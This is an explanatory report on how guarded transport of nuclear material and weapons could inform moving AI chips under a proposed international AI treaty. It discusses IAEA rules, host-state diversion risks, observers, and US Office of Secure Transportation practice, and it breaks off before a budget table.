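# Escorted secure transport of sensitive items and its application to AI chip shipments

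## Why AI chips might have to be moved, and what an escort does

Escorted secure transport means moving valuable or dangerous goods with people who watch over them. Governments move nuclear weapons, plutonium and chemical weapons this way, and private carriers do the same for cash and expensive electronics. The escorts may be there to fight off an attack, record what happens to the cargo, or both.

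AI chips may also need to be moved under escort. Several proposed international AI agreements depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. Under one of them, governments would move most clusters of chips into a limited number of monitored buildings, and someone would have to make sure that all the chips being moved arrived.

### Chips, racks and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Manufacturers mount several chips, often eight, in one server. Data-centre operators stack servers in racks and cable the racks together into clusters. Some newer products are whole racks, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work as a single machine. Hauliers therefore usually load crated servers or full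 racks rather than loose chips.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set this capacity at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number (989 × 16 = 15,824). The unit ignores memory and networking, which also matter for AI training, though Scher and colleagues consider them less important than raw speed.

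### The one detailed plan for gathering chips

That work is a draft treaty with commentary, dated November 2025. Its four authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would stop states from training AI models above a certain scale. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips and check how owners use them. The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

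*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. This plan is the only one of them that includes chip consolidation, and so the only one that would need convoys to collect chips already in use. Six of the eight would track newly produced chips, which also have to travel from factory to data centre, so guarded shipments could matter under other agreements too.

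The central term in the draft is "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast enough connection, or work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered. Adding a third in the same building makes a covered cluster, and a GB200 NVL72 is one by itself. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares that quantity to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

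The paper derives the 16-H100 threshold from training times. Its proposed treaty would require monitoring for training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total and prohibit those that use more than 10²⁴. The paper estimates that 16 H100s, run at realistic but optimistic efficiency, need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a cluster just under the threshold could therefore secretly do a little training at the monitored scale, but would need far longer to reach the prohibited scale.

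AI chips might have to be moved because remote checking is not yet secure enough and inspectors cannot be stationed in thousands of small server rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, but a capable attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip controls that could withstand attack by a state. Until then, they see no feasible alternative to inspectors with physical access, short of destroying the chips. Gathering the chips in fewer places also makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Secure on-chip controls could eventually make remote checking reliable enough that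 many small clusters might never need to be moved.

### What the draft requires of a transfer

Under Article V, each member state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster on its territory. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The Technical Body can demand further consolidation if it finds that a state has spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, which would mean more shipments.

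A state must give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and wait for its approval. Inspectors have the right to observe the transfer. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states must also agree with the Technical Body on routing, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state may move chips for safety or security reasons without prior notice or approval, but it must report the move as soon as practicable and let the Technical Body verify it afterwards. This exception is sensible in a flood or a war, but it also lets a state lawfully move chips with no foreign observer present.

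The Technical Body may demand chain-of-custody records but does not have to. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on American export controls, gives an idea of what they would contain. It proposes that auditors follow a random sample of chips through contracts, bills of lading, shipping manifests, transport logs and the intake records of the receiving facility. It rejects a full trace of every chip as infeasible, because resellers in several countries may handle the goods. A move from a university basement to a monitored data centre involves far fewer people, so a record for every server looks realistic there, although the people who fill it in could still falsify it.

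Chips would still have to be moved after consolidation. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so moving them requires the same care as moving new servers. A state that leaves the treaty must send all its covered clusters abroad into approved custody or make them permanently inoperable during its 12 months' notice. Those shipments could be the largest, and the states sending them could be the least willing to do so.

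### 120 days or two years

Appendix D of the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Most stay where they are, with monitoring added; some may move later |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | No rule given |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Relocated to secured facilities |
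| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Relocated, once the authorities have found them |

The largest data centres have enough power and space to serve as monitored sites, so their chips can stay where they are unless a building cannot be secured. Clusters below 1,000 have to move. Scher and colleagues add that international inspectors "accompany all major chip transfers to ensure accounting", but they do not define "major". Article V lists accompanying the domestic authorities during transfers as one of the ways member states monitor consolidation, but it does not require inspectors to travel with every shipment.

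Most AI chips are in relatively few, very large facilities, but most clusters are small. Under this timetable, most chips would therefore never be moved, and escorts would handle many small loads. A cluster of 200 H100s, for example, is 25 eight-chip servers, or one or two truckloads. The total amount of hardware moved depends heavily on clusters of between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, for which the timetable has no rule.

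The timetable also fits badly with Article V, which allows 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, while the appendix allows two years just to register the smallest of them. Part of the gap arises because owners must report every covered cluster by day 100, and the remaining time is for finding clusters that owners did not report. This does not explain the whole gap. According to the notes to Article V, centralising chips "could take longer" than locating them, since the receiving facilities may first need to build more capacity, and the notes suggest a staged deadline as an alternative. The choice of deadline makes a large difference to escort planning, because four months, with the first two weeks taken up by the notice period, would mean a surge of shipments that a state could hardly staff from existing forces, whereas two years would allow a steady programme.

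### Who would guard the trucks

No article of the draft treaty assigns anyone to protect chips in transit. Article X, on information and inspections, covers intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once the treaty's governing council calls a challenge inspection, the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may meanwhile search vehicles that leave it. The article also provides "secure transit", but only for whistleblowers and their families. Article XII permits force, including the seizure of chip clusters, against those who try to build superintelligence, but it creates no guard force for lawful shipments. Appendix D sends domestic and international personnel to big data centres on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, but it does not have them guard chips that leave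 the site.

Armed protection would thus fall by default to the state where the shipment starts or travels, or to the carrier the owner hires. The omission may be deliberate, since the paper leaves many details to later annexes. The paper also doesn't specify what such protection would have to achieve. The nuclear field has the most developed vocabulary for describing this.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) are guidance for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A workshop text, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2011), reproduces the agency's definitions. Physical protection has three tasks:

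- Detection starts when a sensor or a person notices a possible attack. It is complete only when someone has established what caused the alarm.
- Delay is anything that lengthens the time an attacker needs to get in or out, such as a lock, a reinforced trailer or an immobilised vehicle.
- Response is the arrival of people with the arms, equipment and training to stop the attack.

The three work together as a race against the clock. Protection succeeds if

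time to detect + time to respond < time the attackers need.

Suppose, for illustration, that thieves need 25 minutes to stop a truck, break it open and drive off with the servers. If a control room confirms the alarm after 5 minutes and police need another 15, the police arrive with 5 minutes to spare. If confirmation takes 15 minutes, the police arrive 5 minutes too late. A strong lock doesn't help until someone knows the thieves are cutting it. Armed escorts shorten both delays, because they notice an attack at once and are already with the cargo. Not every escort is armed, however. In the IAEA's terms, a "guard" may patrol, monitor, escort a transport and give the first response, while "response forces" are armed by definition and may be stationed elsewhere.

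### Thieves, insiders and the state itself

Three kinds of adversary might want to take chips from a convoy. Outside thieves are the most familiar, and criminals have already stolen AI hardware in transit. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, and there is a black market for the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Detection, delay and response are well suited to stopping outside thieves, who have to break in and have limited time to do it.

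Insiders are people who use their authorised access to steal or to help others steal. A driver or dispatcher knows the route, may hold the keys, and can delay an alarm, which makes the first two tasks of protection much less effective. The usual remedy is to have people check one another. The two-person rule, for instance, requires at least two knowledgeable people to be present to verify that whatever is done with the material is authorised. This works as long as the organisation wants to catch the insider.

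The remaining adversary is the owner of the chips or the host state, meaning the state where the shipment starts or through which it travels. This is the central case for a treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to evade verification come from well-resourced states, and the MIRI draft treaty anticipates that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips. A journey offers an opportunity to cheat because the hardware has left one inventory and not yet entered the next. A cheat would not have to take much at a time, either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that acquiring chips illicitly, "for example during transport", becomes easier as the quantity needed for a violation falls. Under the MIRI draft, three missing servers are enough to form a covered cluster.

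Physical protection does little to stop a host state from seizing the chips, because the state runs it. The IAEA's first principle is that responsibility for a physical protection regime within a state "rests entirely with that State". The state decides which threats its guards must be able to defeat, and the IAEA's definition of those threats mentions outsiders and insiders but not governments. A government that wants the chips already controls the alarms, the keys and the response force, so more guards or thicker doors would not help. Foreign guards would help little, since a few of them could not defend a convoy against a national army.

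If a convoy set out with 800 H100s and arrived with 760, and the government reported a hijacking, other states could not tell whether the theft was real or staged. The guards' statements, the police file and the damaged trailer would all come from that same government.

### Witnesses, and the other kind of escort

An observer who travels with the shipment and reports what happens would help the other states, and would have no duty to defend the cargo. The observer would check serial numbers at departure, keep the load in sight or under seal, and check the numbers again on arrival. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors do similar work inside data centres, counting chips and installing cameras so that declared chips do not leave unnoticed.

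Guards fail if the cargo is lost, but an observer who reports the loss promptly and truthfully has still done the job, because the report allows other states to act. Even if guards deliver every chip safely, a foreign government gains no assurance if it has only their word for it. Guards need weapons and training, while an observer needs independence from the host state and a way to communicate that the host cannot cut.

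Under the MIRI draft, a state confronted with such a report would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A challenge inspection might follow, but only if the treaty's governing council agreed by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. An observer already on the truck needs no vote, so the right to observe transfers matters more than its brief mention in Article V suggests.

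In arms control, "escort" has a different meaning. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines an "in-country escort" as people whom the inspected state chooses to accompany and assist foreign inspectors. The state must do everything in its power, through such an escort or by other means, to ensure the safe conduct of the inspectors and their equipment from the border to the site and out again. Its representatives may also stay with the inspectors while they work, provided they do not delay or hinder the work. These escorts answer to the inspected state, and their job is to look after and observe the inspectors, not to guard cargo.

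A chip convoy with foreign observers could well have both kinds of escort, with armed guards for the servers and host-state officials for the observers. In many countries both groups would work for the same government.

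## International rules for protecting nuclear material in transit

In 1979, states first agreed on common rules for guarding nuclear material on international journeys. The rules now consist of a treaty that sets binding duties, IAEA recommendations on how states should carry them out, and a more practical guide that covers only transport. Together they determine which state must protect a shipment at each point of its journey, a question the MIRI draft treaty leaves open for chips.

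### The Convention and its Amendment

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) opened for signature in March 1980. It covers plutonium and uranium "used for peaceful purposes" but not military material, so the road convoys that carry American nuclear weapons follow national rules alone.

Under Article 3, each party must protect nuclear material on its territory during international transport, at the levels set out in an annex. Article 4 forbids a party to export material unless it has received assurances that the material will have this protection throughout the journey. The same condition applies to imports from countries outside the treaty. Parties must also name a contact point for emergencies, help one another recover stolen material on request, criminalize the theft and embezzlement of nuclear material, and prosecute or extradite suspects.

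The original treaty's rules on crime and recovery applied to journeys within one country, but its protection levels did not, unless the route crossed international waters or airspace. An amendment adopted in 2005 narrowed this gap by requiring each party to run a protection regime for civilian nuclear material and facilities at home, with a legal framework and a responsible authority, though it leaves the details to the state. The amendment did not enter into force until May 2016. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency lists 138 parties in *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, and the IAEA has scheduled their second conference for April 2027. Domestic rules would matter even more for chips, because consolidation would mostly move servers within a country.

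### The IAEA's recommendations and their revision

The IAEA defines guards and response forces in its recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. A panel of experts wrote the first version in 1972, and the IAEA published the current one in 2011. The IAEA's accompanying implementing guide, *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (2015), covers the security plan for a journey, the assessment of its weak points, and the duties of carriers and states when material goes missing.

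None of this guidance binds a state by itself. Some bilateral agreements make the recommendations binding, according to Everton, Bayer and Carlson's *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (2010). Many states also refer to them in national law. The American export rule reproduced by FindLaw (2025) requires recipient countries to provide protection "at least comparable" to Revision 5, which gives countries that want to buy American nuclear material a practical reason to follow the guidance.

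Revision 5 is still current, but the IAEA is working on a successor. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) schedules drafting until February 2027, comments from member states between July and October 2027, and publication in the second quarter of 2029. The WNTI (2025), the nuclear transport industry's association, lists the revision as under way in its summary of a 2025 committee meeting. The structure and level of detail will stay the same, but the drafters will tidy up definitions and consider new text on insiders, computer security and emerging threats. The IAEA has also issued newer technical guidance on transport, described in Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*.

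### Material categories and what they require

The rules follow a graded approach, in which material that could do more harm in the wrong hands gets more protection. An annex to the Convention sorts material into categories, with Category I the most dangerous. The quantities below are for material that has not been in a reactor, and the uranium quantities include only the isotope uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
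|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

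Uranium enriched to 90% reaches Category I at about 5.6 kg of metal, because that amount contains the 5 kg of uranium-235 required. At 20% enrichment, it takes 25 kg. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% never rises above Category III, whatever the quantity, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

Fuel that has been in a reactor may drop one category while it gives off more than 100 rads per hour at one metre, because the radiation would endanger a thief. This "self-protection" may not deter an attacker who is willing to die. The IAEA lists concerns about self-protection, along with the changing terrorist threat, among the reasons for the revision that led to the 2011 text.

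For Category II and III shipments, the sender, receiver and carrier must make arrangements in advance. The parties on the exporting and importing sides, which may be companies, must also agree on when, where and how to transfer responsibility for the transport. Category I shipments need all of this, plus constant surveillance by escorts and close communication with response forces. When a Category I shipment is stored on the way, it must be in a guarded area with a physical barrier, and only people vetted as trustworthy may enter.

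The Convention does not set the number of escorts or require them to carry weapons. The 2011 recommendations encourage states to arm the guards on Category I shipments where national law allows it, and to compensate with other measures where it does not. They also call for a control centre that tracks the shipment and can communicate with the convoy and the response forces.

### Planning a journey against a defined threat

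The recommendations also contain planning rules that apply to almost any valuable cargo. Planners should keep the journey short and limit transfers between vehicles, since each transfer exposes the cargo and brings in new people. They should vary times and routes so that an attacker cannot use past journeys to plan an ambush, and tell as few people as possible about the shipment in advance.

These rules can conflict, because convoys that always take the shortest route are predictable, while a detour adds hours on the road. Restricting information is also difficult when foreign governments have a right to it. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of a chip transfer, and details of the shipment could leak during those two weeks. The notice could give the inspectorate the serial numbers and destination, with the exact hour and route kept within a small group, including the observers, until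 shortly before departure.

A protection system must be able to defeat the attackers, both outsiders and insiders, described in the state's official "design basis threat". The description would cover details such as their number, weapons, tools and inside knowledge. For example, a state might specify eight people with rifles and cutting tools, helped by a dispatcher who knows the route. Planners can then work out whether the guards and response force would stop this group in time. If not, they must strengthen the vehicle, add guards or bring the response force closer.

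Without such a description, nobody can judge whether four guards are enough. But a system that can stop the attacker described may still fail against one the description leaves out, so the description needs regular updating. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, argues that the drafters of Revision 5 barely anticipated today's drones, cyberattacks and AI.

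### One shipment across two borders

Suppose a company in state A sends 3 kg of unirradiated plutonium by road through state B to a laboratory in state C, and all three states are parties to the Convention. This is a Category I shipment.

| Stage | State that must ensure protection | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | A | Obtain assurances for the whole route and inform B in advance |
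| Journey through A | A | Keep the cargo under escort and response forces within reach |
| Border between A and B | A, then B | Pass on responsibility without a gap |
| Journey through B | B | Provide the same level of protection, although B neither sends nor receives the cargo |
| Border between B and C | B, then C | Pass on responsibility again |
| Journey through C | C | Protect the cargo until it arrives at the laboratory |

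A and C may agree that C will collect the assurances instead, in which case C must also inform B. If thieves attack in B, B must inform the other states concerned as soon as possible. A and C must help with recovery if B asks, but the Convention does not give their police the right to cross the border and look for the plutonium.

A state's duty to protect the cargo changes at the border, but the carriers may hand over somewhere else. Suppose a truck is taking plutonium from state A to state B, and the carriers have agreed to hand over at a depot 40 km inside B. The first carrier will still have the plutonium for those 40 km, although B is already obliged to protect it, and guards from A may have no right to carry weapons there. The two governments therefore need to decide in advance who escorts the truck to the depot, who commands if there is an attack, and what both sides check before signing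 for the load. The amended Convention includes the principle that a state's responsibility continues until it has properly passed to another state, but this helps only if the two states agree on when that has happened.

At sea, a state must protect material on ships under its jurisdiction only when they are travelling to or from that state. If a ship registered in state D carries plutonium from A to C, Article 3 places no duty on D during the ocean crossing. Protection during the crossing then depends on the exporting state's assurances, so these are especially important on long voyages, such as shipments of plutonium fuel from Europe to Japan.

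### Weak enforcement and the missing adversary

The Convention does not provide for inspectors to check that a convoy has the required escorts. Parties report their relevant laws to the IAEA, but they may withhold any information that would endanger their security. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opted out of both when it joined. Any party may leave with 180 days' notice.

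Outside experts visit states through the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. NTI reports more than 100 of these missions since 1996, over half of them since the publication of Revision 5. States request the missions voluntarily, so they are more useful for helping a government improve its protection than for reassuring other states that doubt it.

The export condition has more force because a supplier can refuse to ship until the condition is met. The MIRI draft would similarly let its inspectorate withhold approval of a transfer. But refusal works less well for domestic consolidation, because a government that wants to hide chips may be happy to leave them where they are.

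Revision 5 deals only briefly with insiders, although NTI says they were involved in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. NTI wants the new edition to call for dedicated insider programmes with regular reviews. More than half of all thefts reported to the IAEA's incident database since 1995 happened during transport, according to Heather Looney, an IAEA official quoted by Counter-IED Report. The database also includes less dangerous radioactive material, so the figure does not show that thieves often rob guarded Category I convoys.

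For an AI treaty, the Convention's most serious limit is that, like the IAEA's recommendations, it does not guard against the host state. It criminalizes dangerously taking or moving nuclear material "without lawful authority", but a government can give its own officials that authority. NTI urges the IAEA to consider threats from states, but it is concerned with attacks on nuclear plants and coercion of their staff, not with a state quietly taking its own material.

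In the nuclear field, a separate system addresses that problem. Under IAEA safeguards, international inspectors check inventories and seal containers to detect diversion by states. A chip agreement would need the equivalent of both systems on the same journey. It would also need a second threat description, written by the treaty's inspectorate rather than the host. That description might assume an adversary who commands the guards, issues the official documents and can hold observers at a checkpoint for several hours.

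### Categories for chips

Much of the nuclear procedure would suit chips with little change, including assurances before departure, notice to transit states and a written time and place for each handover. Checking the cargo might even be easier, because servers are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium often travels as powder, which people have to weigh and measure. Inspectors would still sometimes have to open a server or test it, since a matching label does not prove that the right chips are inside.

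A category table for chips would have to be based on computing capacity, counted in H100-equivalents, instead of mass. Mass works for plutonium because a bomb needs a certain amount of it, but a server's weight is a poor guide to what it can compute. Eight chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 16 H100-equivalents, even if they weigh the same as eight H100s. The table could also place a complete rack in a higher category than the same number of loose chips, because a thief would also get the connections between the chips.

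Rules for chip shipments would need to rate resale price separately from usefulness for training AI. A small load of new chips might need strong guards because thieves could resell it for millions of dollars. A truck full of older chips might attract few thieves but still need an observer, because a state evading a treaty could use them to train AI.

In both fields, senders can avoid stricter rules by splitting shipments. If the company in state A split its 3 kg of plutonium into two journeys of 1.5 kg, each would fall into Category II and no longer require constant escort. Similarly, five vans carrying two eight-chip H100 servers each would deliver 80 chips in total, but each van would be at MIRI's limit, not above it. A chip table should therefore count everything that moves between the same owners or sites over several months, not just what is on one vehicle.

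Chips that only work with a code held by the inspectorate might justify a lower category, much as highly radioactive fuel does, though the history of treating such fuel as self-protecting is a reason for caution. A lower category would be reasonable against ordinary thieves, but against a state it would depend on whether the lock could withstand months of work by a well-equipped laboratory.

Thresholds for chips would also need regular review, and the limits would probably have to fall over time, because better training methods allow the same 16 H100s to produce a more capable model each year. The Convention's two-kilogram figure for plutonium has not changed since 1979, and that amount is as dangerous now as it was then.

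## How the United States moves nuclear weapons by road

The US government has moved nuclear weapons in guarded road convoys for about fifty years, and its published documents show how detection, delay and response work in practice. The Office of Secure Transportation (OST) runs the convoys. OST is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

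### Why commercial carriage ended

The United States has moved nuclear weapons and their materials since 1947, at first using both commercial and government transport. According to NNSA, terrorism and other violence in the late 1960s led officials to review shipment security. The review led to new regulations and equipment and, in 1975, a dedicated transport division in Albuquerque, New Mexico (NNSA's budget documents date it to 1974). The division redesigned its vehicles to keep unauthorised people away from the cargo, reduced its use of commercial carriers and moved to an entirely federal operation, which let the government vet and discipline drivers, guards and dispatchers directly instead of through a contract with a haulier. The division has been called OST since 2002.

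OST carries complete weapons, weapon parts, enriched uranium and plutonium within the 48 contiguous states. Much of this is routine industrial traffic. Components with a limited life, such as reservoirs of tritium gas, need regular replacement, and warheads travel for inspection, refurbishment or dismantling. OST's customers include the Department of Defense, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other parts of the Department of Energy. No other organisation provides this service, so there is no substitute if OST's trucks or staff become unavailable.

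### A mission from request to delivery

A mission starts with a customer's request. OST weighs requests against its capacity and tries to forecast demand several years ahead, since it takes that long to hire agents and build vehicles. Its operations centre passes each task to one of three regional commands, in Albuquerque, Amarillo (Texas) and Oak Ridge (Tennessee). The command chooses the agents and assigns their roles, and the operations centre tells the customer who is coming. The customer's site compares two lists of names and turns away anyone not on both.

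The cargo travels in a heavily modified tractor-trailer. The current model, the Safeguards Transporter, is designed to protect the cargo in an accident and to slow down anyone trying to break in. NNSA does not publish how the design does this.

Armed federal agents escort the trailer in other vehicles. They are allowed to use deadly force to prevent theft, sabotage or a takeover of the cargo, and they train to defend it and to recapture it if it is stolen. They also lead the emergency response after an accident or attack, and some are medics. In the IAEA's terms, they are both guards and response forces, so the trailer only has to delay attackers until the agents defeat them.

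Albuquerque also has a control centre that tracks the location and status of every convoy and stays in contact with it around the clock. The centre keeps a directory of federal and state emergency services across the country, so it can call for help even if the convoy cannot. OST staff brief police and other emergency services in advance about what the convoys do and how to work with federal agents in an emergency. A general briefing can prepare a local officer without revealing a date or route.

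Other rules are about ordinary road safety. Convoys avoid bad weather and can shelter at secure sites chosen beforehand. An archived page from 2009, NNSA's *Secure Transportation*, sets a top speed of 65 miles per hour, even on roads with a higher limit. Agents could travel for at most 32 hours before they had to be given the chance to sleep for eight hours in a stationary bed. Rest stops conflict with the IAEA's advice to keep journeys short, but exhausted drivers are also a danger.

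When OST collects a load, an agent signs a receipt as an administrative step in the chain of custody. The receipt certifies that the listed material has been received and that the agent knows the safety and security rules for it. OST says that no one can ever take physical possession of the material alone, so control of the cargo does not depend on one agent's honesty.

### Choosing and checking the agents

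According to the job notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, applicants for courier jobs need at least a year of experience protecting people or property, for example in the armed forces, the police or a private security firm. They do not need a degree, but most must be under 40 when they start. Starting pay is about $79,000 to $82,000, depending on location. Recruits must pass medical and psychological examinations and obtain a "Q" clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets.

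They then attend an academy at Fort Chaffee, Arkansas, where they learn tactics, drive tractor-trailers and qualify with their weapons by day and by night. Anyone who fails a required qualification loses the job. Qualified agents must keep their weapons qualifications up to date and pass a fitness test twice a year that includes running a mile in eight and a half minutes. Later training covers spotting surveillance, advanced driving and mock battles against an attacking team.

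The basic course for escorts lasted 21 weeks (147 days) in 2010. If a state started training similar escorts on the first day of the MIRI draft treaty, none would graduate before the treaty's 120-day deadline.

Agents must also hold certification under the Human Reliability Program (HRP), the Department of Energy's main defence against insiders in its most sensitive jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires it of everyone who transports or protects nuclear explosives, and of people who know about weaknesses in the protection of such shipments. A planner who never touches a truck may therefore need it too. Certification lasts no more than 12 months, and renewal depends on four reviews:

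- A supervisor considers the person's behaviour, including signs of deceit, money trouble, aggression or unusual stress.
- Medical staff assess physical and mental health.
- Managers evaluate the person's record, including the results of random drug and alcohol tests, which take place at least once a year.
- Security officials check that the person should keep the clearance.

Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test. Participants must report their own problems and worrying behaviour by colleagues. Officials must decide against anyone whose eligibility is in any doubt.

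According to the Department of Energy's *WHAT IS THE HRP?*, a person whose alcohol test shows 0.02 or more, a quarter of the usual American limit for drivers, must go home and stay off HRP duties for 24 hours. A confirmed positive drug test means immediate removal. An NNSA spokesperson said in E&E News' *Investigation reveals troubles in nuclear security force* that permanent loss of certification ends an agent's career at OST.

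### Where the checks failed

The Department of Energy's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, has examined OST repeatedly, often after complaints from staff. The best-known findings concern alcohol. The office's *Inspection of Allegations Relating to Irregularities in the Human Reliability Program* (2010) confirmed 16 alcohol-related incidents between 2007 and 2009 among about 597 agents, trainees and other staff, or fewer than one incident per hundred people a year.

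Two of the 16 incidents happened during missions, while the vehicles were in a secure place and the agents were off duty overnight. In 2007, police arrested an agent for public intoxication, and in 2009 they handcuffed and briefly detained two agents after an incident at a bar. The inspectors considered these incidents infrequent but a potential vulnerability. According to the Taipei Times, NNSA replied that the inspectors had found no agents driving drunk on duty and no systemic problem. Both points are fair, but a drunk agent in a public bar could still reveal something about the mission.

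The same inspection found weaknesses in how the HRP was run. OST had not recertified 17 people on time and should have suspended them from HRP duties until it did. Administrators did not know how many files of damaging information about staff they had, or exactly where all of them were.

The duty to report colleagues has also proved unreliable. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding Human Reliability Program Unsuitable Reportable Behaviors* (2014) confirmed seven incidents over ten years in which a squad commander and other agents had shown uncontrolled anger, hostility or aggression. Nobody had reported them as the rules required, and senior officials said this had left them unable to act. Agents who depend on one another in danger may be reluctant to report a colleague, particularly one who outranks them.

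In the most serious published case, on 14 July 2011, an agent from the Amarillo command joined a mission while temporarily suspended from the HRP and without a current weapons qualification. Some officials knew about the suspension, and one asked a superior to keep the agent off the mission. The superior did not intervene, but later said that the agent had orders not to enter the customer's secure facility. The agent went in anyway, gained access to a nuclear weapons storage area and signed the receipt for the cargo. According to OST, the agent always had an escort there and never had physical possession of the material.

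The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2015) mainly blamed the agent's disobedience, but also found gaps in the system. The operations centre gave the customer the agents' names but had no information on who was suspended, so the customer's check at the gate could not catch OST's mistake. OST also had no written rule requiring certification for everyone in the agent's role on that mission.

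The response was also slow. Department policy allowed 24 hours to establish the facts of a suspected security incident, but OST did not open its inquiry until 20 July. One official said he had reported the incident on 15 July, while managers said they first heard of it on the 20th. The inspectors could not establish who was right. NNSA had no evidence that it had formally notified the agency whose site the agent had entered. OST later added another check of HRP status before missions and began including only certified agents on the lists it sends to customers.

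More recent reviews have been milder. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Office of Secure Transportation's Agent Qualifications for Work Performance and Missions* (2023) concluded that agents met the conditions for their work, though partly because the Secretary of Energy had extended some deadlines during the pandemic. The department had suspended drug and alcohol testing in April 2020, and OST did not resume it until June 2022. Of the 57 HRP files the inspectors sampled, 44 showed that no testing had taken place, and none of the files mentioned the suspension. Training records were also inconsistent, although managers said no unqualified agent had ever gone on a mission as a result.

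The pandemic weakened one of the main defences against insiders for two years while the convoys kept running. NNSA's *Office of Secure Transportation (OST) keeps up its critical mission* (2021) reports that OST completed all its missions even at the height of the pandemic. A chip agreement would need a rule for emergencies, because a state could use a real one as an excuse to suspend checks it already disliked.

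Two other reviews, both by the DOE Office of Inspector General, ended without recommendations. *Alleged Administrative Leave Abuse at the Office of Secure Transportation* (2023) dealt with leave, attendance records and a travel card. *NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation and the Strategic Survivability Research Group, LLC* (2024) rejected allegations of medical negligence and of cancelled training. OST had kept some medicines more than four years past their expiry dates, but there was a national shortage, and the contractor's medical director had approved their use. The contractor had also held all 12 major training events for medics due between 2019 and 2022.

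### Ageing vehicles and a rising budget

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Secure Transportation Capabilities* (2012) examined whether OST could take on more work. It found that OST had met its customers' requests so far and expected to continue doing so, but with old equipment and tired staff. OST's limit for an armoured tractor, the vehicle that pulls the trailer, was ten years or 500,000 miles. All 43 of its tractors were over the age limit but not the mileage limit. OST had planned to invite bids for new ones in 2008, but it spent the money on aircraft and communications and did not invite bids until 2012.

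Agents averaged 712 hours of overtime in fiscal 2010, or nearly 14 hours a week, and 38% of them averaged 902 hours. OST had concluded in an earlier study that 800 to 1,000 hours a year was unsustainable because of fatigue. Yet agents had used only 73% of the weeks when their units were available for missions. The number of unused weeks is therefore a poor measure of how much more work an escort force can take on.

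OST also had trouble predicting demand. It expected requests to move 44% more packages in fiscal 2017 than in 2010, but it had checked its forecasts against actual shipments only once, for 2006, when customers shipped 85% of what it had forecast. Planning for chip convoys could be even harder, because nobody would know at the start how many undeclared clusters there were.

Funding has since risen quickly. The figures below come from NNSA's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Each US fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 2027 started in October 2026.

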